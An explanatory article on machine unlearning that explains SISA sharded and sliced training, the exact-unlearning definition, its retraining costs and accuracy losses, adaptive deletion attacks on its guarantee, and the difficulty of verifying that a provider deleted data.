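# Sharded training for data deletion (SISA) and the argument that unlearning cannot be verified from a model's weights

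## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influences it, usually because a person wants their data deleted. Erasing the record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Training a new model without the data is sure to work, but it is slow and expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a cheaper way to get the same result, called SISA training, which splits the training data so that a deletion requires retraining only one part of the system. In 2021 an overlapping group, also centred on the University of Toronto, argued that nobody can tell from a model's weights, or even from a log of its training, whether the provider (the party that trains the model and must carry out deletions) has unlearned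 anything. Understanding either work requires knowing what "no longer influences" means, which depends on how training works.

### How a model comes to depend on its data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines an input, such as an image, with the weights layer by layer to produce an output, such as a label. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. It starts from random weights and uses a loss function, which measures how far the output for an example is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

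Trainers rarely compute the gradient on the whole dataset at once. They draw a minibatch, a small random group of examples (32 is a typical size), and the average gradient over that group gives one update. Write w(t) for the weights after t updates and η for the learning rate, the constant that sets the size of the step. Then:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (average over the minibatch of the gradient of the loss at w(t))

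An epoch is one full pass through the data. Training usually takes many epochs, each with the minibatches in a new order. The provider may save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at some point in training.

The final weights are the starting weights plus all the updates, but removing an example's influence takes more than subtracting its own updates, because each update depends on the weights left by all the earlier ones. An example that shifts the weights at step 10 changes the updates computed from every other example from step 11 onwards.

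A toy case shows why reversing an example's recorded update can fail to remove its influence. A model has a single weight w, which is also its prediction, and its loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on the example 4 moves the weight to 2, and training on the example 10 then moves it to 6. Subtracting the first update of 2 leaves the weight at 4, but training on the 10 alone would have moved it from 0 to 5. The results differ because the second update was 4 and would have been 5 without the first.

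Anyone can work out the correction by hand for one weight and two steps, but when Bourtoule and colleagues wrote, nobody had an efficient way to do it for a deep network. The closest tools were influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training data. They use second-order derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and it was not obvious how to use them to find one example's effect on the weights. Randomness in training adds to the difficulty, because the order of the minibatches varies between runs, and so can the timing of parallel hardware. Two runs on identical data may therefore end at different weights.

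If the provider saved a checkpoint of the weights before an example first entered training, it can cleanly remove the example's influence by returning to that checkpoint and training onward without the example. This helps very little in ordinary training, because the first epoch covers the whole dataset and every checkpoint after it carries some trace of all the data.

### Where the demand came from

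Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". The right applies on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and its exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research. Bourtoule and colleagues say that California's Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's PIPEDA have similar provisions. They also misread the European duty as one of taking "reasonable steps" towards erasure. In Article 17, that phrase describes a separate duty to tell other organisations holding the data that the person has asked for erasure.

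The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, ran a coordinated inquiry into the right to erasure in 2025 and received answers from 764 organisations. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data rights, and reports that organisations have difficulty deleting data even from ordinary back-ups.

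Article 17 does not mention models, and it is hard to determine whether a set of weights contains anyone's personal data. The EDPB says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it, so regulators have to judge case by case whether a model counts as anonymous. If a provider broke the law in building a model, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. When judging proportionality, the regulator may consider whether the provider could correct the violation by retraining. A provider that can remove data cheaply and credibly can therefore propose doing so as an alternative to destroying the model.

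The technical problem is older than the regulation. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang of Columbia University, named it "machine unlearning." Privacy was only one of their reasons for wanting to remove data. An attacker may have planted bad examples in a malware detector's training data, or a recommendation engine may have learned from incorrect entries.

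Cao and Yang solved the problem for models that depend on the data only through a fixed set of sums. The easiest case is a naive Bayes spam filter, which estimates how often a word such as "prize" occurs in spam by dividing one count by another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 spam messages contain the word. Unlearning one of those 300 means subtracting one from each count, which gives 299/999. Retraining would produce the same number, but the subtraction doesn't require going back to the other 999 messages. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that learns in this way, they cut the time to forget an example from more than a day to under a second.

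This works because the algorithm fixes which sums it will compute before it starts. Gradient descent also computes sums over the data, but each one depends on the results of earlier steps. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang proposed removing the example from the sums behind the final state and then resuming training until the model converges again. On PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files, this took an average of 2.4 rounds, against 42 for retraining, though the running time hardly differed because the dataset had only 65 files. If the algorithm can converge to only one state, as it does in PJScan, the result is exactly what retraining gives. But a neural network can converge to many different states, and Bourtoule and colleagues object that the result can then be arbitrarily far from that of true retraining unless training is very short, and deep networks take many steps.

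Cao and Yang's standard also has a weakness. They counted unlearning as complete if the resulting system matched one that retraining could produce, which is a lenient test when the starting weights are random. A provider could keep the old weights, train a little more on the retained data (the data left after the removal), and argue that some retraining run might have started from those weights. This is possible, but its probability is practically zero, so a sound definition has to take probability into account.

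### The Toronto definition

Bourtoule and colleagues describe the problem as a game between an honest provider and its users. When a user withdraws a data point, the provider must erase it, replace the model with one that could plausibly have been trained without it, and convince the user that it has done so.

Their definition gives "plausibly" an exact meaning. Train on a dataset that includes the point, then unlearn the point. Because training involves random choices, doing this over and over would yield a whole distribution of models, some more probable than others. Training on the dataset without the point yields a distribution too. The procedure achieves unlearning when the two distributions are identical. For a forget set F, meaning the training data that is to be removed, a dataset D, a training algorithm A and an unlearning procedure U, the condition is:

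distribution of U(D, F, A(D)) = distribution of A(D without F)

*Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still defines exact unlearning with this equation. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that, on every input, the predictions have the same distribution. Since different weights can give the same predictions, a procedure could meet their definition without meeting the Toronto one.

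Comparing an unlearned model's weights with those of a retrained model is not a reliable test of whether data was removed. Two honest retrainings on the same retained data will usually end at different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing. A match proves little either, because different datasets can lead to the same weights, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out. Suppose that training without the forget set gives model X seven times in ten and model Y three times in ten. An unlearning procedure that always returns X fails the definition, even though honest retraining could also have produced X. The definition therefore applies to procedures, and a single set of weights cannot satisfy or violate it. This becomes important when someone other than the provider wants to check that the data was removed.

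Retraining from scratch on the retained data is the reference because it trivially meets the condition, since both sides of the equation become the same. It is also easy to explain to a person who wants their data removed. The comparison assumes that the provider keeps the other training settings unchanged, so if the forget set helped the provider choose those settings, the definition does not cover that influence. The main drawback is that retraining a modern deep learning model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, according to Mercuri and colleagues.

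An unlearning method can save computation by not retraining everything, as long as there is evidence that its output could have come from retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues take the algorithm itself as that evidence, because it guarantees the same distribution of models as retraining if the provider implements it correctly. They assume the provider is honest, which a regulator can't always do.

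Exact unlearning meets the definition in full, yielding the same distribution of models as training without the forget set. This can be done by repeating all of the training without that data, or with methods such as SISA, which organise the original training so that less of it needs repeating. Approximate unlearning alters the trained model so that it is close, by a stated measure, to one retrained without the forget set. It is usually faster, but how much it achieves depends on the measure.

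### Privacy bounds, deleted records and refusals

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record before anyone requests deletion, whereas unlearning removes the influence of particular records on request and leaves the rest at full strength. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing any one record change the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, where the trainer chooses ε in advance. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so each person's influence is small, but Bourtoule and colleagues stress that it is not zero. They are also right that setting ε to zero would not solve the problem. One could then swap the records one at a time until the whole dataset had changed without changing the distribution of models, so the model would have learned nothing from its data. The bound also loosens as the forget set grows. For 100 records at ε = 0.1,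 the factor is e^10, or roughly 22,000.

Deleting the stored record is necessary but far from enough to remove its influence. Cao and Yang describe a colleague whose friend borrowed his laptop and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The colleague deleted the search from his history but kept getting news about the show on his phone, because the system had already used the search to infer his interests.

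Training a model to refuse is a different method, in which the provider trains the finished model further on examples of declining certain requests. The new updates start from weights that the unwanted data has already shaped, and they aren't designed to reproduce what training without that data would have given. The model may behave well and still not meet the Toronto definition at all. A filter that blocks certain outputs doesn't change the weights. The EDPB lists such filters separately from techniques applied after training "that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but that phrase groups removal with suppression, which doesn't count under the Toronto definition.

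### Removing data and removing knowledge

So far, the data to be removed has been a list of specific items, such as photographs or purchase records. This is the original meaning of unlearning, and surveys still use it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), for instance, defines unlearning as removing the influence of specific training samples while preserving as much of the model's performance as possible.

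People also use "unlearning" to mean removing a body of knowledge or an ability, which is judged by a different standard. Mercuri and colleagues treat unlearning a whole class as a similar but separate task and leave it out of their survey. Bourtoule and colleagues set aside cleaning up deliberately corrupted training data for a related reason. That task only requires recovering the lost accuracy, so their guarantee would be far stricter than necessary.

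The gap is widest when the knowledge is dangerous. Suppose a developer exactly unlearns fifty virology papers so that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. Under the Toronto definition, the unlearning is complete, but the model may be about as helpful as before because textbooks and other papers in the retained data cover the same material.

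## How SISA training works and what it guarantees

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training avoids much of the computation of retraining from scratch when the forget set consists of specific records. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to work with almost any kind of model and to need few changes to an existing training pipeline.

### Training in shards and slices

The provider first divides the training data at random into S disjoint parts, called shards. With S = 20, a dataset of 600,000 examples gives shards of about 30,000 examples each. The provider then trains a separate model, called a constituent model, on each shard. The constituents normally have the same architecture and training settings, but no information passes between them during training. In ordinary distributed training, by contrast, machines working on different parts of the data pool their gradients, so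 every part influences all the weights.

Inside each shard, the provider divides the data again into R slices and adds them to the training one at a time:

1. Starting from random weights, train on slice 1 for a set number of epochs and save a checkpoint.
2. Continue from those weights on slices 1 and 2 together, and save another checkpoint.
3. Go on adding one slice per stage. The last stage uses all R slices, and its weights are the finished constituent model.

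With slicing, the provider adds the training data in stages and so has a checkpoint from just before each new slice was added, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

Most stages of sliced training use only part of the shard. If the provider spreads the epochs evenly over the stages, an average epoch covers (R + 1)/(2R) of the shard, which is just over half when R is large. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore multiply the number of epochs by 2R/(R + 1), or nearly two, so that sliced and unsliced training process the same number of examples. Slicing suits any model that can continue training from a saved state, as neural networks can. It doesn't help with decision trees, which the provider has to rebuild whenever new data arrives.

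To make a prediction, the system gives the input to every constituent and combines their outputs. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Another is to average the scores that the constituents assign to each label and pick the label with the highest average, which takes into account how strongly each constituent favors each label. Suppose two of three constituents score an image 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", while the third scores it 0.05 and 0.95. A majority vote gives "cat", but averaging gives "dog", with a score of 0.62 against 0.38.

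Suppose a user asks the provider to delete a photograph that is in slice 8 of the 10 slices in shard 13. The provider removes the photograph, loads constituent 13's checkpoint from the end of stage 7, and repeats stages 8, 9 and 10 on the remaining data. The new checkpoints from those stages replace the old ones, which the photograph had influenced. The other 19 constituents stay the same. If the photograph had been in slice 1, it would have influenced every saved checkpoint of constituent 13, and the provider would have to retrain that constituent from random weights.

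### What sharding saves

Running times vary with hardware and software, so Bourtoule and colleagues measure the work a deletion requires by the number of data points the provider has to retrain on. They checked this measure by timing training runs on growing portions of two datasets, SVHN (images of house numbers) and Purchase (shopping records), and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of points. The formulas below count each point once, however many epochs the training lasts, and do not yet include slicing. They also assume that each request is equally likely to fall on any shard.

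Take a dataset of N points and K deletion requests that the provider handles one at a time. The first request removes a point from a shard of N/S points and leaves N/S − 1 to retrain. By the time the i-th request arrives, its shard may already have lost points. Each of the i − 1 earlier requests had a 1/S chance of falling on that shard, so the expected loss is (i − 1)/S, and the expected cost of the i-th request is:

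N/S − 1 − (i − 1)/S

Adding this up over all K requests gives the total:

(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S)

When K is small compared with N, the term K × N/S accounts for nearly all of the retraining, so doubling the number of shards roughly halves it.

The provider can also collect the K requests and handle them together, retraining each affected constituent only once. A given request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of affected shards is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). Each holds N/S points, and the provider leaves out the K deleted ones, so the expected cost is:

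N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

Here is what the formulas give for 600,000 points in 20 shards:

| Requests | Handling | Points to retrain with SISA | Points to retrain from scratch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one at a time | about 300,000 | about 6,000,000 | 20 times |
| 10 | in one batch | about 240,700 | about 600,000 | 2.5 times |
| 60 | one at a time | about 1,800,000 | about 36,000,000 | 20 times |
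| 60 | in one batch | about 572,300 | about 599,900 | 1.05 times |

Batching deletion requests reduces the computation for both methods, but it helps full retraining far more, because ten requests then need one run instead of ten. With SISA, ten requests fall on about eight different shards, so the provider still has to retrain about eight constituent models. Sixty requests fall on about 19 of the 20 shards, so SISA saves only about 5 percent of the computation needed for one full retraining run. SISA is therefore most useful to a provider that has to act on each request promptly.

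Bourtoule and colleagues say that SISA stops being useful beyond about three deletion requests per shard in a batch. This limit hardly depends on the number of shards, S, because the chance that a shard receives none of 3S random requests is (1 − 1/S)^(3S), which is close to e^(−3), or 5 percent, unless S is very small.

If the provider can predict who will ask for deletion, it can reduce retraining by using those predictions instead of assigning data to shards at random. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest sorting the data by the probability of a deletion request and filling each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a fixed limit of one or less. The data most likely to be deleted then ends up in a few small shards, which are quick to retrain on. The researchers warn that people against whom a model is biased may be especially likely to request deletion, and that grouping their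 data could make the predictions less fair.

### What slicing adds

Slicing saves part of the work of retraining the affected constituent. Stage i trains on i of the R slices, so its cost is proportional to i, and the full run of stages costs 1 + 2 + … + R = R(R + 1)/2 units. If the deleted point is in slice r, the provider skips stages 1 to r − 1 and saves r(r − 1)/2 units. The fraction of the work still to do is:

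1 − r(r − 1)/(R(R + 1))

The point is equally likely to be in any slice, and the average of r(r − 1) over the R slices is (R² − 1)/3. Putting that into the formula gives the expected fraction:

1 − (R − 1)/(3R) = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

With one slice the fraction is 1, so there is no saving. With 50 slices it is 0.673, and it stays above two thirds however many slices are used, so the expected speed-up from slicing never exceeds 1.5 times. The saving is limited because the early stages are short and the late ones are long. A provider that skips the first half of the stages saves only about a quarter of the work, and one that deletes a point from an early slice saves almost nothing.

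In the best case, the deleted point is in the last slice, so the provider repeats only the last stage and the speed-up is (R + 1)/2, or 25.5 times with 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues combine this with the gain from sharding and give a best-case speed-up of (R + 1)S/2 for one request. With 20 shards and 50 slices, that is 510 times, but the expected speed-up is only about 30 times, and nearly all of it comes from sharding. In the example of ten separate requests, using 50 slices would reduce retraining from about 300,000 points to about 202,000.

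The gain from slicing shrinks quickly when several requests in a batch fall on the same shard, because the provider must retrain from the earliest affected slice. With many slices, the expected share of the shard's training that must be repeated rises from two thirds for one request to five sixths for two and nine tenths for three. Slicing also takes more storage, since 20 shards with 50 slices each require 1,000 checkpoints.

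### The guarantee and its conditions

SISA unlearning is meant to be exact. The deleted point never influenced the constituent models trained on other shards. The affected model restarts from weights the point didn't influence either, and repeats the rest of its training without it. The resulting system therefore doesn't depend on the point, as long as the rule for combining predictions doesn't.

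The standard of comparison in this argument is another SISA system trained from scratch on the retained data. The guarantee does not cover comparison with a single model trained on all the retained data, which could be considerably more accurate because each SISA constituent learns from only a fraction of the examples.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, proved that a close variant of SISA can give the same distribution of models as full retraining. Their definition covers a whole sequence of deletion requests. It requires that, except with probability γ over the requests, the probability that unlearning gives a model in any particular set is at most e^α times the probability under full retraining, plus β. They show that all three numbers can be zero if nobody chooses requests in response to what the provider has published, which makes the two distributions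 identical, as the Toronto definition requires.

Their proof requires the provider to assign each point to one of the twenty shards at random, independently of the other points. In their analysis of how much retraining deletions require, Bourtoule and colleagues instead assume that the provider shuffles the data and cuts it into equal parts. Two deletions from one shard then leave it with 29,998 points and the others with 30,000, which a new equal split of the remaining 599,998 points would never produce. The difference is tiny and probably harmless, but it means that the distributions aren't strictly identical. Sorting the data by the probability of deletion has a similar defect, because the boundaries between shards would fall in different places if the provider started again without the deleted point.

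SISA's deletion guarantee depends mostly on isolation between the constituent models. If they exchanged gradients even once, each would carry some influence from every shard, and a deletion would require retraining them all. Isolation also rules out boosting, a common way to improve a group of models by training each one to correct the errors of those before it. Shared preprocessing can break isolation less visibly. For example, programmers often subtract the average brightness of the whole dataset from every image, and that average includes a small contribution from each deleted photograph.

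The rule for combining predictions must also not be learned from training data. Majority voting and averaging meet this condition because they have no parameters to learn. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an additional model to decide which constituent models to trust on a given input. This improved accuracy modestly, and the provider would have had to retrain the additional model whenever someone asked to delete data it was trained on.

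A shared pretrained model is a more serious exception, because providers have a strong reason to use one. Constituents trained on small shards are less accurate on difficult tasks, and Bourtoule and colleagues recover much of the lost accuracy by starting every constituent from a model already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Their guarantee then covers only the data in the shards. If someone wants a photograph removed and it was in ImageNet, it has influenced the starting weights of every constituent, and retraining on one shard does not remove that influence. They criticise a rival removal method for relying on pretraining with public data that its guarantee does not cover, and the same criticism applies to SISA when the constituents share a pretrained model.

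Training settings raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The provider usually chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs once, by trying several values, and uses them for all the constituents. A deletion does not reverse any effect the forget set had on that choice, and the Toronto definition leaves this effect out. The effect is likely to be slight because it passes through only a few numbers, but a provider could avoid it by choosing the settings using data that nobody will ask to delete.

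Bourtoule and colleagues assume that each data point is in exactly one shard, because that minimizes retraining, but they also discuss copying useful points into several shards to improve the constituent models. Deleting a copied point then means retraining every constituent whose shard contains it. This works if the provider knows where all the copies are. If the same photograph entered the dataset twice under different file names, the provider could correctly follow the procedure for one record while the other still influenced the model.

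One person may have contributed many records, and the batch formula applies to them too. If a user's 60 photographs are scattered at random over 20 shards, a single deletion request can force the provider to retrain about 19 constituents. The provider can avoid this by assigning all of each user's data to the same shard.

### Requests that react to the published model

The guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on the random choices made in training. SISA saves work by keeping most of those choices, such as which points share a shard and which random weights each constituent started from. If people request deletion without regard to the model, the old choices are statistically equivalent to new ones. But people can learn something about those choices from the published model, and if they react to it, they may remove data in a pattern that depends on the choices. Full retraining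 avoids the problem by making all the choices again.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a deliberately simple model that works as a lookup table. It gives the right label for any example in its training data and a blank for everything else. The dataset contains two copies of each example, the provider divides it at random into three shards, and the system takes a majority vote:

1. Two copies of an example fall into different shards with probability 2/3. Two of the three constituents then know the label, and the vote is correct.
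2. If both copies fall into the same shard, only one constituent knows the label, and the two blanks outvote it.
3. Someone looks at the published predictions and requests the deletion of every example that the system labels correctly.
4. SISA deletes them as it should. The only examples left are those whose copies share a shard, and the system gets every one of them wrong.

Full retraining would randomly divide the remaining examples again and get about two thirds of them right. Starting from 30 pairs, about ten would remain after the deletions. A new random division would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of putting both copies together in all ten cases, whereas SISA always ends in that state. The ratio between these probabilities grows without limit as the dataset grows, so even a much looser version of the guarantee fails. SISA does remove the deleted records from the data behind every constituent,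 but it doesn't guarantee that the system could plausibly have come from training on the retained data alone.

The effect also appears with neural networks. Gupta and colleagues trained SISA systems with two and six shards on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and two simpler image datasets, assuming that the provider publishes the constituents. Networks tend to be overconfident about their own training examples, so the attacker guesses that each example belongs to the shard whose constituent is most confident of the right label. The attacker then deletes the examples that seem to belong to half of the shards. After full retraining, the constituents from the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others half of the time. With SISA and six shards on CIFAR-10, they were less accurate in roughly 92 percent of 300 trials. The attack worked even though only 30 percent of the guesses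 were right, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

Keeping the constituents secret doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the attacker saw only the system's final labels for 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones. Each constituent copied the label of the nearest training example if that example was near enough. Deleting 200 or more correctly labelled examples produced a measurable departure from full retraining.

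These attackers make coordinated deletions of about half the data in the neural network experiments and at least a fifth in the experiment with digits. The results refute the claim that SISA is exact no matter which deletions are requested, but they do not show how far the system departs from retraining after a few ordinary deletions. That difference may well be very small.

Still, deletion requests commonly depend on the model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees no reason to ask for deletion when a company releases a language model, but changes her mind some weeks and several updates later, when the model has begun to reproduce her personal information. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) describes a larger case, in which security researchers publish an attack that exposes a minority group in the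 training data, and members of that group then ask for deletion together. People often want their data removed because of what a model reveals, so a guarantee that excludes such requests leaves out many of the people with the most reason to make them. According to Cianfarani and Cohen, definitions with this gap remain popular among researchers.

A provider can't close the gap by collecting requests after release and handling them in one batch, because the attack on the lookup table uses only the first set of predictions. The exact guarantee that Gupta and colleagues prove covers only requests that don't depend on any published model, including the first. Cianfarani and Cohen use the term "nonadaptive" more loosely, for requesters who look at the first model but ignore all later ones.

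Adaptive requests can also reduce a model's accuracy, even when the model is fully retrained and the unlearning is therefore exact. Cianfarani and Cohen trained image classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them, a thousand at a time. Accuracy was 83.2 percent after random deletions and 81.6 percent after deleting the images that contributed most to accuracy, in an order fixed at the start. It fell to 62.7 percent when the requester re-estimated the contributions after every round. This is close to a worst case, since the requester knows the entire dataset and is trying to do harm.

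Gupta and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds for adaptive requests, though in a weaker form, if everything the provider publishes is differentially private with respect to the randomness of training. This hides the division into shards and the other random choices, rather than the records, so that nobody can learn enough about those choices to tailor their requests to them.

The remedy requires two changes to SISA. The provider fills each of the k shards separately, including every point with probability 1/k, so a point can be in several shards or in none. With 20 shards, about 36 percent of the data would go unused. The provider also adds noise to the vote and publishes only the noisy result. Every prediction still reveals a little about the shards, and once the total reaches a fixed privacy budget, the provider has to retrain everything with new random choices. If ε and δ set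 the budget and each prediction uses ε′, full retraining comes due after about this many predictions:

ε²/(8 ε′² ln(1/δ))

For ε = 0.5, δ = one in a million and ε′ = 0.01, the budget lasts for 22 predictions. That setting also adds so much noise that if 20 constituents all chose the same label out of ten, the exponential mechanism, a standard way of adding noise to a vote, would select that label only about 11 percent of the time. Adding less noise would use up the budget even sooner. Gupta and colleagues concede that their theorem won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings, and hope later work will improve the constants.

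They also tried adding much less noise during training than the theorem requires. This defeated their own attack, meaning the results no longer differed detectably from full retraining, though a better attack might still succeed. They describe the loss of accuracy as modest. That is fair for the handwritten digits with two shards, where accuracy fell from 97.1 to 95.7 percent before any deletions, but on CIFAR-10 with six shards it fell from 57.2 to 48.4 percent. A provider that wants an exact guarantee against adaptive requests can retrain the whole system with new random choices, but then it loses the savings that SISA was designed to provide.

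### Trusting the provider

Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the provider carries out this procedure honestly. To help users trust that it does, they suggest that the provider could release its code and the authorities responsible for the right to be forgotten could audit it to confirm that it implements SISA correctly. They think this would be enough, because a correct implementation cannot let the deleted point influence the new weights.

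SISA is unusually well suited to such an audit because an inspector can check each step without understanding what the network has learned. The steps are to look up the shard and slice, load a checkpoint, and train on the data that remains after the deletion. Mercuri and colleagues propose a more demanding audit for unlearning methods in general, using a "certificate of unlearning" that would give auditors enough information, including source code, to repeat any past removal and check the result.

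But code shows only what a program does when it runs, so inspectors would also need evidence that the provider ran it for a particular request, found every copy of the data, and replaced the old constituent with the new one. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge that trust may be unwarranted when the provider has reason to cheat, and that providers often keep their models secret. They leave open whether anyone could verify unlearning under those conditions.

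## What sharding costs in practice, and how far it scales

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on six datasets. They classed Purchase, SVHN and MNIST (handwritten digits) as simple tasks, and CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet as complex ones. The complex datasets contain photographs with many more labels, and Mini-ImageNet has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the main experiments, they split the data into 20 shards of 50 slices each and deleted about 0.003 percent of it in one batch. They compared the computation this required with the computation needed to retrain a single model on all the retained data.

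| Dataset | Examples | Requests | Reported speed-up | Speed-up from sharding alone | Examples per class per shard | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 8 | 4.63 times | 2.97 times | about 6,250 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 18 | 2.45 times | 1.66 times | about 3,020 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.36 times | 1.16 times | about 64 | 19.45 points (top-5) |
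| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 8.01 times | 5.39 times | about 64 | 16.7 points |

The batch formula gives the speed-up from sharding. On Purchase, eight random requests fall on an expected 6.7 of the 20 shards, so the provider retrains on about 84,100 points instead of 249,992, a 2.97-fold reduction. Slicing accounts for the rest of the reported speed-up, a factor of about 1.56 on Purchase, 1.48 on SVHN and 1.18 on ImageNet. The Purchase factor is slightly above 1.5, the most that slicing can give on average. For random requests, sharding and slicing together have expected speed-ups of about 4.2 on Purchase, 2.2 on SVHN and 1.4 on ImageNet, which are close to the reported figures.

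The speed-up on ImageNet is small because there were many deletion requests, and the difficulty of the task has little to do with it. Deleting the same percentage of a larger dataset means more requests, and 39 requests fall on about 17 of the 20 shards. On Mini-ImageNet, which has similar photographs, the researchers used the same kind of network but made only four requests, and SISA was eight times faster.

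The saving from sharding depends on the average number of requests per shard, which is the deletion rate times the number of examples in a shard. At the limit of about three requests per shard, slicing still gives a total speed-up of about 1.2 times. A provider whose dataset grows can keep the saving by adding shards of the same size, but must then run more models for every prediction.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real deletion rates are around one in a million, much lower than the rates they tested. At that rate, ImageNet would receive one or two requests per batch, and sharding alone would make retraining about 16 times faster. But they base their estimate of the deletion rate on Google's experience with requests to remove search results, and people may ask to have training data deleted at a different rate.

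### Why accuracy falls

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels. A single network trained on all of ImageNet reached 92.87 percent by this measure. Bourtoule and colleagues report in their main result that SISA lowered accuracy by 19.45 points. Elsewhere they report an average loss of 16.14 points when the constituent models vote and 11.77 points when the system averages their scores, so the method of combining predictions matters a good deal on hard tasks. The method made no significant difference on Purchase and SVHN.

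Accuracy falls mainly because each constituent has too few examples of each class. A single model trained on ImageNet learns each class from about 1,280 photographs, but with 20 shards a constituent has about 64. A large network can memorise a set that small without learning features that carry over to new images. ImageNet is ten times the size of Mini-ImageNet but has ten times as many classes, so its constituents have equally few examples per class. The loss is large on both datasets. Simple tasks have the same problem if the provider uses enough shards. With more than 20, accuracy on them fell by more than 5 points.

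Combining the constituent models recovers only part of the accuracy lost to sharding. Ensembles usually work best when their members make different mistakes, but SISA's constituents share an architecture and training settings. Tuning each one separately might help, but it would require many more training runs.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the ensemble was consistently more accurate than a single model trained on a twentieth of the data, so the provider has a reason to keep all the constituents even though each is weak. If accuracy didn't matter, the provider could easily reduce retraining by using the single model. Nineteen in twenty deletion requests would then need no retraining, so the expected amount of retraining would be a twentieth of SISA's if requests were handled one at a time.

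Another remedy is to assign whole classes to shards, so that each constituent has every example of the classes it learns, but then neither constituent learns to tell its own classes from those in the other shard when there are two. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with two shards of five classes each. The slices within each shard also contained different classes, so the network tended to forget early classes as it learned later ones, and the researchers had to mix some earlier data back in. Accuracy was 69.7 to 73.9 percent before removing a class and 67.8 to 71.1 percent afterwards. Ordinary networks exceed 90 percent on CIFAR-10, though this was a small experiment in which training took about a minute.

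Slicing, by contrast, did not reduce accuracy as long as Bourtoule and colleagues increased the number of epochs to make up for the short early stages of training. It does require storing checkpoints, but storage is cheap. They quote cloud prices of 2 to 6 cents per gigabyte per month, against 25 to 90 cents per hour for the cheapest graphics processors. Their ImageNet network takes up about 100 megabytes, so storing 1,000 checkpoints would cost between $2 and $6 a month.

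Starting all the constituents from a model pretrained on ImageNet reduced the accuracy loss. With CIFAR-100 split into 10 shards, SISA lost about 4 points of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice, and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy. The pretrained weights already encode general visual features, so each constituent has less to learn from its few examples. This experiment used a different dataset and half as many shards as the ImageNet experiment, so it doesn't show how much pretraining would have reduced the 19-point loss on ImageNet.

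### Sharding by expected deletion rate

Bourtoule and colleagues also simulated a provider that knows how likely different people are to request deletion. They divided SVHN among three imaginary countries:

| Country | Share of the data | Requests per million data points | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77 percent | 3 | 38 percent |
| Second | 10 percent | 30 | 49 percent |
| Third | 13 percent | 6 | 13 percent |

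Their rule gives every shard about the same expected number of deletion requests, and it produced 19 shards. Accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for equal random shards, but they report that the provider had fewer points to retrain on.

That saving is hard to explain from the rule itself. If every shard is equally likely to receive the next request, the expected number of points to retrain on is the average shard size, N/S, the same as with random shards, because the larger shards offset the time saved on the smaller ones. To lower that number without adding shards, the provider has to let the small, high-risk shards receive more requests than the others. For example, dividing the three countries into 12, 5 and 3 shards would cut expected retraining by about a fifth compared with 20 random shards.

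The rule also changes how much influence each group has on predictions. The second country has a tenth of the data but fills about nine of the 19 shards, because its shards are a tenth the size of the first country's. In a majority vote, nearly half the votes therefore come from constituent models trained on very little data, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues leave the problem of how to combine predictions from unequal shards to later work.

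This makes the fairness problem harder to predict than the original warning suggests. Grouping the data of people whom the model treats badly could give them less or more influence on predictions, depending on how many shards their data fills. The constituent models trained on those shards would also lose the most data as deletion requests came in.

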